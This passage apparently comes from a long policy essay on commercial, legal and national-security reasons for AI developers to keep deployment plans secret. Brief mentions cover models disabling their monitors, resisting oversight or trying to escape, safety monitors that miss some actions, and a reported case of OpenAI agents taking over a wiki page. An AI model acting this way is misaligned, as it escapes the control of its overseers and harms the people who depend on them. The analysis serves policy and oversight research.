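Secrecy about methods also delays rivals for only a limited time. Within about a year of GPT-4's release, Google and Anthropic had both announced models that they claimed matched or beat it. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and modify, now trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie. Rivals got this close without detailed published plans. Publication might help them get closer, but nobody has measured by how much.

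### Which parts of a plan are trade secrets?

Under the main federal statute in the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret
- it has actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

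The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers business information as well as technical information, and "plans" are among its examples. An owner can sue someone who steals a trade secret, but loses the protection by publishing it. Competitors may still lawfully learn a secret by inventing the same thing independently or by taking apart a product to see how it works.

Suppose a developer has found a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. If only a few employees can see the details, the method easily qualifies as a trade secret. Publishing it would let every rival make the same saving, so the developer would lose most of the method's commercial value.

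Developers can also have a commercial reason to keep a release date private, but only until the model is out. A rival that knew a model was coming out on 14 May could launch its own on 12 May, or offer discounts to customers whose contracts end in April. Publishing only "the second quarter" would help rivals less.

Developers have a much weaker commercial reason to keep a stopping condition private. For example, a developer might plan to suspend internal use of any model that disables its monitoring during a test. Knowing this would not help a rival build a better model. A rival might want to predict the pause so that its sales staff could prepare, but it would also need the test results. The developer benefits when customers and regulators know about the condition. It does have a reason to keep the exact test questions private, because anyone who had them could train a model to pass, but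 it can publish the condition without them.

A company may keep a stopping condition private even if it isn't a trade secret, but it would need a reason other than the loss of valuable property.

### What customers might do with a plan

Announcing a better product early can stop people buying the current one. The standard example is the Osborne Computer Corporation, which went bankrupt in 1983 after talking publicly about its next machine while it was still selling the old one. People have disputed how much the announcement contributed to the bankruptcy.

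AI developers are less exposed to the risk that customers will delay buying because they know a new product is coming. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much its customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and a customer who pays by use can keep using today's model until the next one arrives. A customer deciding whether to sign a long contract, such as a bank, has more reason to wait.

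Developers also worry that a frank plan would frighten customers. A hospital might read that its supplier expects future models to resist oversight, and choose a supplier that has published nothing of the kind. Losing even one big customer can hurt a developer's revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Protos' *LIVE*, a report from the day Anthropic's shares listed. Its revenue over those months was roughly $33 billion, so those customers provided an average of about $1.7 billion each.

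So far, disclosing dangers doesn't seem to have driven many customers away. OpenAI had said publicly that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and the company's sales surged after the September launch, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Its next major model, GPT-6.2, had a more mixed reception, and sales stalled. Customers appear to have cared more about how good the models were than about the disclosed risk, though OpenAI might have sold more of Astra if it had disclosed less.

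Publishing stopping conditions could also lose a developer revenue. A business that has built its software on a model will want to know what could make the developer withdraw it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it might discover a model's capabilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain it. A detailed list of triggers could lead a cautious customer to split its spending between two suppliers, mainly because the customer now understood a risk it was already taking.

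### Suppliers, lenders and lawsuits

A developer that published how much computing power it needed, and by when, would reveal to its suppliers how badly it needed them, weakening its bargaining position. Some of those suppliers are also rivals. Anthropic buys computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all develop their own AI models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion by the end of September 2026, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. With commitments that large, even slightly worse terms would cost the company billions of dollars.

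However, suppliers already learn a great deal from the orders they receive, and a plan can easily describe what a company will do with its models without stating how many chips it wants to buy.

Lenders and investors have a better reason to care about stopping conditions. TechCentral.ie reports Anthropic's warning that many of its commitments are due however the business performs. If a developer pauses a model for three months, it may lose the revenue and still owe rent on the data centre. A lender who reads that such a pause is possible might charge more interest.

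It's hard to find a case where disclosure has hurt a developer's fundraising. OpenAI recently cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The cut followed months of unusually open statements about pauses and dangerous capabilities, but investors had also become more worried about OpenAI's finances. Hindustan Times reports that the company's annualised revenue was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook. Neither report shows that disclosure caused the cut.

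Lawyers worry that someone will treat the plan as a promise. If a company writes that it will have outsiders test every model before internal use, and then skips one, customers might claim it misled them and shareholders might claim they overpaid for their shares. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has long brought cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

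A company can reduce this risk by labelling intentions as intentions, explaining what might change them, and publishing changes promptly. But its lawyers may prefer vaguer wording. They might replace "we will pause if a model disables its monitor" with "we may take appropriate action", which is safer for the company but less useful to readers.

### What changes when a developer joins the stock market

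Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, in June 2026, and publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It has since listed, raising $81 billion in the biggest public offering ever. OpenAI is still private and expects to list in the first half of 2027. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI wouldn't rush to go public, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

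A company that sells shares to the American public has to give investors a prospectus describing its business, the main risks, how it will use the money, and known trends likely to affect its results. It doesn't have to include a product calendar or its rules for internal use.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic spent 93 of 335 pages on risk factors, while SpaceX spent 38 of more than 250. Anthropic warned that AI now contributes to its own research and could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In an amended filing, Anthropic added that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, although it had not found that any current model exceeded that threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch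 report, says Anthropic admitted it had not always noticed significant accelerations immediately.

Anthropic's S-1 filing also gave investors something close to a strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Readers of a deployment plan would want to know this, but they would also want to know when Anthropic expects to close the loop and who could stop it.

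Some of the gaps exist because a prospectus is written for investors. Anthropic had to tell them how a disaster might damage their investment, so its descriptions of rogue models tend to end with a warning about harm to the business. People who own no shares are more interested in what the company would do to prevent the disaster.

#### Limits on what a company can publish

A company preparing an offering has to be careful about what else it publishes. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it generally can't offer shares before it files publicly, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Rule 135 allows a bare notice of a planned offering. In June, Anthropic (2026) used it to announce the confidential draft, and disclosed little more than the type of shares and that it hadn't set their number or price. After the public filing, written offers have to follow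 the SEC's rules for prospectuses and related documents.

A private company preparing to go public may keep publishing ordinary factual information for customers, but the rule that protects such statements doesn't cover forecasts. A deployment plan consists largely of forecasts and intentions, so a cautious lawyer would want to delay publishing it or put it in the prospectus.

These limits affect how a company publishes its plans more than whether it can publish them. Anthropic updated its safety roadmap in the month it filed, and Amodei announced the pretraining delay in November. A company could publish a plan well before an offering, or include it in the registration statement and accept the liability.

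A company is strictly liable for material false statements in its registration statement, so investors can sue even if it made an honest mistake. Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in 1995, but excluded initial public offerings from it. Courts may still reject a claim if the company accompanied its forecast with specific warnings.

Once a company has listed, the safe harbour generally protects a forecast if the company labels it clearly and explains what could make it wrong, or if investors can't prove the company knew it was false. Anthropic could therefore publish a target date in 2027 with much less risk than in its prospectus. The safe harbour wouldn't protect a false statement about the present, such as a claim that a committee already reviews every internal deployment when none does, even if Anthropic labelled it "forward-looking".

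#### Do investors find out first?

Some large investors can learn about a company before the public does, because American law lets companies sound them out before an offering. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week after the company disclosed financial details at an event before its public filing, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The article mentions only financial details, so it isn't evidence that these investors saw plans for future models.

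A company going public has to publish its registration statement and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts formally pitching the shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Once it has listed, Regulation FD requires it to tell the public any important information that it gives selectively to analysts or shareholders, unless they have agreed to keep it confidential. Anthropic now has less freedom than OpenAI to brief favoured investors on a major change of plan before telling everyone else. It can still keep the plan from everyone, because a listed company has no general duty to publish everything investors would like to know.

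### Why one company might wait for the other

Many of these costs depend on whether rivals publish too. In an example with invented numbers, suppose two developers, A and B, each expect a profit of 10 if both keep their plans private. Suppose each published plan shifts 3 units of profit from the publisher to its rival, but also makes an accident less likely, which is worth 1 unit to each company. A shared benefit is plausible because Anthropic has told investors that an accident with anyone's frontier model could bring a backlash against the whole industry.

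| | B publishes | B stays private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A publishes** | A gets 12, B gets 12 | A gets 8, B gets 14 |
| **A stays private** | A gets 14, B gets 8 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Suppose two competing developers, A and B, each choose whether to publish their deployment plans. If B stays private, A's payoff is 10 if it also stays private and 8 if it publishes. If B publishes, A's payoff is 14 if it stays private and 12 if it publishes. A therefore does better by staying private whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 10 each, although both would get 12 if they both published. A rule requiring both to publish would get them 12 each without putting either at a disadvantage to the other.

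This result assumes that the companies' plans are about equally valuable. If A is well ahead and publishing its plans shifts 6 units to B instead of 3, a common rule leaves A with 9 and B with 15. A would then have a commercial reason to oppose the rule, even if it cared about accidents. A third developer not bound by the rule, perhaps in another country, could also read both plans without publishing its own.

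Mowshowitz sees similar reasoning in Anthropic's position on slowing down. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. But slowing down is a far greater sacrifice than publishing a plan. OpenAI published its perplexity scores without waiting for its rivals, so a company may sometimes decide that going first is worthwhile.

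### How antitrust law complicates an agreement

The two companies might try to reach the better outcome by agreeing to publish together. However, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have long worried that competitors who exchange information will use it to coordinate prices or output.

The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies share. An agreement to publish who approves internal deployments would do little to help them fix prices. But if they told each other their release dates and planned prices for next year, they could avoid launching at the same time and charge more. Courts also tend to be more suspicious of private exchanges than of public ones, because customers can use public information to shop around.

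Disclosing plans publicly doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, described on a public call with analysts how his company would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. A developer that announces "we will delay our next model if our competitor delays too" has a very different purpose, but its lawyers would notice that it is also making an offer that depends on a competitor's cooperation.

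A safety motive may not make an agreement between developers legal, either. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement to publish safety rules restricts competition much less than a ban on bidding, so a court could well allow it. An agreement to pause at the same capability threshold would be legally riskier, because the companies would be jointly limiting what they sell.

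Developers can reduce their antitrust risk by lobbying together for a disclosure law, which antitrust law generally permits, and then each complying with it separately. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Antitrust law is a decent reason to be cautious about joint plans, but it doesn't stop one company from publishing its own governance rules.

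### Less creditable motives

A company might also keep a plan private because it expects people to dislike it. Journalists could criticise the plan, employees could object, and lawmakers could use a published date as a deadline for new rules. A company with these motives could easily cite competition instead, since outsiders can't check how much a rival would gain from seeing the plan.

Anthropic has told investors that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring political backlash, according to Protos. This is good evidence that the company sees a risk in speaking publicly, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has withheld a plan for that reason. Similarly, OpenAI failed to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki page, but there is no record of why.

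Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its filing to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. The filing's 93 pages of risk factors are some evidence against this interpretation, although he points out that much of the filing is repetitive boilerplate.

OpenAI has called for regulation and published a date for its automated researcher, which a company determined to avoid lawmakers' attention would not have done. But firms can be open about distant goals and secretive about next month's internal deployments, which criticism might still change.

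### There may be no plan to publish

A company can't publish a plan it doesn't have, and Soares and Hubinger have both suggested that Anthropic lacks a complete one. Parts of Anthropic's filings are consistent with this. NDTV Profit reports that the company told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. According to UA.News, Anthropic also doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and it was still considering how to change its scaling policy to preserve human control.

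A company can have good reasons to decide its plans late, since it may learn something important from the next model. But after committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, the company would find it awkward to tell investors that nobody has agreed what would make it stop, and much easier to say that the plan is commercially sensitive.

Outsiders could tell these situations apart without seeing any sensitive material. A developer could let an auditor confirm that a written plan exists, that the board has approved it, and that it contains stopping conditions. The auditor would publish only those facts. Rivals would learn almost nothing useful from them, so a developer that refused would struggle to justify its refusal by citing competition.

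## What national-security reasons are there for secrecy?

Even if commercial rivalry doesn't justify secrecy, a developer can still argue that hostile governments and criminals would read a published plan. The public has more reason to accept this argument than the commercial one, because people outside the company would suffer if someone stole a dangerous model. The strength of the argument depends on which part of the plan the company wants to withhold.

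### What an attacker could use

A detailed deployment plan could help a foreign intelligence service steal a model's weights. If the plan reveals that 40 engineers can copy them, that an outside contractor runs the badge system, and that backups will stay unencrypted until June, the service knows whom to bribe, which contractor to hack and how long it has. The developer could instead publish the security standard it is aiming for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes five security levels based on the attackers each should keep out, from amateurs to the most capable states. A company that names its target level reveals very little. Admitting that it is far below that level would give spies some encouragement, though they would probably have tested its defences anyway.

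Commercial satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power lines, so a rival state will find the building whatever the developer publishes. But the photographs won't show which model is training inside. A saboteur who knew that a three-month run would start at a particular site on 3 March could cut the power or insert corrupted data when it would do the most damage. If the published plan gave only the quarter, sabotage would be harder, and the public would still know roughly when to expect a new model.

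Details of dangerous capabilities can also help attackers. If a developer published test results showing that its model could take over a certain brand of hospital pump, criminals would learn which pumps to attack and why the model was worth stealing. Even a vague warning can give someone an idea. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in 1999 that his side had noticed biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make. But hospitals would also need to know that their pumps were vulnerable. OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold while restricting the cyber features that attackers would most want.

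A list of military and intelligence customers would show a hostile state which company to hack, or whose training data to corrupt, to reach an army's systems. A developer can keep such a list secret and still publish its rules for military work. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist. People could take sides in that dispute without knowing about any military operation.

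Safety arguments and stopping conditions are much less useful to an attacker. They explain why the company thinks a system is safe and when it would hold back, which doesn't help anyone find a target, steal a model or build one. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project likewise doesn't expect the arguments in safety cases to help China race faster.

Some details of a deployment plan could help an attacker if published. A safety case that lists the actions a monitor fails to catch would help an intruder who had already got in, so the developer should publish the failure rate and keep the list private. Someone who knew a stopping condition could also set it off deliberately. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced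 AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly came after an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The warning came from an American company, but a hostile state could try something similar. A state that knew a developer would suspend a model after any credible report of a breach could stage one to trigger the suspension. The developer could publish this condition but keep private how it checks such reports.

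### The case for locking down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and would give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage. He also thought American laboratories guarded their work so badly that they were in effect handing it to China. He wanted them to protect model weights and, more urgently, algorithmic secrets, the research insights that make training more efficient. He thought these insights could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. If China stole them, the United States would lose the lead that might otherwise give it some months for safety work.

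His historical example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had measured impure graphite, concluded that it wouldn't work, and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians dispute how much this set back the German programme, but the example shows that a single number can be worth keeping secret.

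Aschenbrenner argues for protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets. A deployment plan contains neither, so his argument applies only to entries that hint at a method, as an order for graphite in 1940 would have hinted at how to build a nuclear reactor.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on AI. He has since said of the AI race that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. When Anthropic objected to the June order, the Pentagon's chief information officer replied that some things mattered more than revenue and a company's valuation before it went public. Both statements suggest that the officials would lean against publishing deployment plans, though neither was discussing that question.

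There is some evidence that people will take serious risks to learn a developer's plans. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device behind a television in one of the company's executive conference rooms. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the criminal complaint alleges that people used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with government. Clayton cited the case when he warned of commercial and state espionage, but he didn't call it state-sponsored. No court has yet established the facts, and even if the allegations are true, they don't show whether the eavesdropper wanted the research or the plans.

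Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, give two broader reasons for caution. Even if 90 percent of the groups trying to build AGI are careful, the least careful 10 percent may be the most likely to build and use a powerful model quickly, so publishing to everyone helps them disproportionately. Publication also can't be undone, while a company that keeps something secret can still publish it later.

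The second reason is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but it applies less well to warnings, because delay is also irreversible when information is useful only for a short time. A company that decides in December not to tell hospitals about a hacking model can still tell them in February, but by then the attacks may have started.

### Could a plan invite sabotage?

A rival state might attack an AI project if it learned what the project was for. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states already have the means and the motive. If one country seems about to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals can spy on the project, disrupt training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The result,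 they argued, is a standoff in which each state holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 units if the other side gained a permanent lead. An attack would certainly prevent that lead, but the rival would lose 20 units to retaliation. The rival expects to gain by attacking if it thinks the chance of a permanent lead is above 20 percent, so a published plan could affect its decision by changing that estimate.

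- If secrecy leaves the rival guessing at 30 percent, it attacks.
- If a developer publishes a plan to automate all its research by spring, the rival's estimate might rise to 50 percent, and it would want to attack before spring.
- If the plan is to stop short of full automation, and the rival can check this, its estimate might fall to 10 percent, and it leaves the project alone.

Publishing deployment plans can provoke an attack or prevent one, depending on what the company intends and whether anyone can verify it. Secrecy is also risky because a frightened government may assume the worst. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted considerable transparency between rivals. They proposed that states make clear which projects would provoke a response, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

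Their scheme is hard to apply because nobody has agreed how close to superintelligence a project must come before sabotage is justified, and a state that can't tell might strike too early or too late. Developers might partly fix this by publishing the threshold at which they would stop, which would give everyone something definite to watch. But a foreign government has little reason to believe an American company's promise without inspections, which only governments can arrange. The company also can't promise that its own government won't later take over the project and ignore the threshold.

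### When secrecy becomes compulsory

So far this has mostly been the developer's choice. American law could limit that choice, but much less than people might assume.

| Legal route | What it covers | Could it stop a private developer publishing its own plan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classified contract | Classified work, and usually unclassified information about that work | Yes, for the parts connected with the contract |
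| Classification of government information | Information the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it | Only for government information in the plan |
| Invention secrecy order | An invention described in a patent application | Only for details of that invention |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy | Only for nuclear data in the plan |
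| Export controls | Controlled technology and, since June 2026, access to certain models | Probably not, if the plan is unclassified and open to everyone |

A company that takes on classified work agrees to let the government review what it publishes about that work. It can refuse such a contract, but a developer that wanted secrecy could accept one, arrange for the contract to cover its most sensitive internal uses, and then tell the public that it wasn't free to discuss them.

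Outside such contracts, officials have limited power to classify a company's documents. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that sets the main rules, lets them classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, and only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had broken those rules, because they couldn't see the information.

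A developer's plan could still include government secrets. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes that designation as classified. A developer that published a rule to delay any covered model by three months might then be unable to tell anyone that a model was covered. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licensing system.

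Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. If it did, the deployment plan would become government information, and officials could classify nearly all the sensitive parts under existing rules.

Invention secrecy orders apply more directly to private work. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security, even if the government had no part in creating it. More than 6,000 of these orders are in force. A company can avoid the process by not filing a patent application. The orders also wouldn't cover a list of who may use a model, because it isn't an invention.

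The Atomic Energy Act goes further than any of these. It makes nuclear weapons data secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government declassifies it. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The act could apply to a developer that published detailed results from testing a model on nuclear bomb design. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI plans secret in the same way, and that law would face a serious First Amendment challenge because American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance.

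The June order to Anthropic came closest yet to compulsion. It treated remote access to a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't one. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis published on Mondaq, calls this use of export-control powers novel, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Two weeks after the order, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

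The order restricted who could use the models but didn't stop Anthropic from writing about them. The law behind it defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, a definition that hardly covers a rule about who can overrule the chief executive. Export rules also generally exempt unclassified information that its owner publishes without restriction. A company might therefore need a licence to email a technical appendix to one researcher abroad, but not to publish it on its website.

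The government can discourage publication without banning it. According to LBC, Anthropic said officials had given it no specific details of their national-security concern and only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, which left it with little to tell its customers. A developer that has seen a competitor blacklisted and its models switched off may omit from its own plan anything officials would dislike.

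### Does secrecy weaken a country?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought that countries overrate secrecy even when they have real enemies. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he argued that an open society would develop better technology than a secretive one over time.

A secret project can't easily get help from outside. Two teams in a laboratory might disagree about whether a monitor will catch a model trying to escape. If the research were open, the team losing the argument could ask independent experts to look at the evidence, but in a secret project it can appeal only to the leadership, who may prefer whichever answer keeps the project on schedule. Kantrowitz expected such disputes to be decided by politics instead of technical merit, which would do the most harm to ambitious projects that need several changes of direction.

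The other reason is corruption. People who don't have to justify their decisions to outsiders can hide waste, delay and favouritism. These habits spread to the next project, and the people who ought to notice often benefit from them.

Kantrowitz allowed that secrecy could work well for a short time. When an open society closes up in an emergency, it still has the scientists and the honest habits that openness produced, so it gains the advantages of secrecy before it suffers the harms. A developer that expects to reach AGI within two years could therefore accept everything Kantrowitz wrote and still keep its plans secret, on the grounds that the emergency will end before secrecy erodes these strengths. It would have to be right about the two years, and it would have to give up secrecy afterwards, when it had a record of success to defend and perhaps a great deal of power.

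Kantrowitz offered few examples to show that secret work inevitably decays. He would need to explain why private companies often develop good products in secret, and the NSA has done secret technical work since 1952 without any obvious collapse. In the 1970s the agency already knew differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method that academics didn't publish until around 1990. This is evidence against inevitable decay, although the agency might have done better with more outside criticism. The case that secrecy does a fixed amount of harm is much stronger than the case that the harm keeps growing.

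His argument is also about whole projects. If a developer published its governance rules and safety case but kept its security arrangements secret, outside experts could join the dispute about the monitor, and the loss he worried about would be much smaller.

### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

Kokotajlo expects rivals to learn what the public doesn't, and he cites the American atomic bomb project as a precedent. He says the project was kept secret from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but that Stalin knew about it.

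Historians support most of this. Vincent Jones, in *Manhattan* (1985), the US Army's official history, describes how the project's leaders hid its purpose from most of the legislators who funded it. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb and asked them to get the money approved without telling other members what it was for. A few senators learned of it in June. "Hidden from Congress" is therefore slightly too strong, but nearly all the members who voted for the money did not know its purpose. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, also supports the claim about motive, reporting that the project's leaders regarded congressional scrutiny as a threat to the work.

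By June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, according to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

But the Manhattan Project did keep its secret from Germany, the enemy that had prompted it. German physicists in British captivity at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Whether a rival finds out depends on how good its spies are, and a criminal group or a small state has nothing like the Soviet spy network. China may well learn what American laboratories are doing, as Kokotajlo expects, without everyone else learning it too.

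Soviet leaders didn't entirely trust the intelligence their spies had stolen about the American atomic bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that some of the reports were disinformation, and Stalin ordered an all-out programme only after the Americans had used the bomb. So an announcement can affect a rival that already has the facts. If a developer published convincing evidence that its models could do most of its research, a government that had been discounting its own spies' reports might start to believe them.

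The comparison works less well in another respect. Fuchs passed on a bomb design, which corresponds to weights and training methods, not to anything in a deployment plan. The closest equivalents to a deployment plan are the project's purpose, who would decide to use the bomb, and against whom. The American public learned those things in August 1945, too late to influence the decision. Kokotajlo's precedent is a good one for that kind of information.

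### How other dangerous fields handle disclosure

Nuclear states keep weapon designs secret but have told their enemies quite a lot about what they were doing. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to give the planned date, launch area and impact area. Neither side had to explain how the missile worked. They agreed to this because a test that looked like an attack could have started a war. The United States has also at times published the size of its nuclear stockpile.

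Biologists have had more trouble publishing warnings without also publishing instructions. In 2011 two research groups made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. But some scientists needed the details to watch for similar mutations in the wild, and nobody had a workable way to share them only with people who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing both, though it split over one of them. Both papers appeared in full.

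Computer-security researchers often give software makers a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish its details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days. In 2025 it also began a trial of announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. This alerts users to the problem without revealing the details to attackers.

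The 90-day deadline works because a software maker can usually repair the flaw. A developer could treat its models' hacking abilities the same way, by warning the operators of vulnerable systems in confidence and publishing the details later. Such a deadline would make no sense for a model's instructions for making a virus, since nobody can fix people's vulnerability to it in 90 days. The developer could still disclose that the model had crossed a threshold and which safeguards would apply.

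Wasil and colleagues, who studied all three fields, recommend that AI laboratories set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams and use a questionnaire to assess each proposed release for catastrophic risks. These boards would decide whether to share research and models, but they could also review deployment plans. A board made up only of staff responsible for preventing leaks and accidents might be too cautious, so the company would also need someone to argue on behalf of the people who want the information.

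### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

Governments could tell each other about their companies' plans without publishing anything. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but what they have announced falls well short of sharing those plans.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House hadn't specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would give the other.

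The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. This exchange would overlap with the safeguards in a deployment plan, but the two governments can compare testing methods without revealing what any company is about to build.

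Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", less than two months after saying that he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them.

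The announced terms don't cover an exchange of developers' plans, and specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster Voice of America weren't expecting anything so ambitious. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one side might alert the other when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Triolo also thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information passed through it.

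An incident alert would also come later than the missile notices of 1988, which gave the other side a day's warning before a launch. The two governments have described the AI channel as a way to tell each other that something has already gone wrong.

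## How much does the law require developers to disclose?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on what frontier developers must disclose, but none of these laws requires developers to publish a deployment plan. They mostly require developers to disclose their safety policies, and their test results when they release a model.

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that use the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a revised version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in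 July with SB 315.

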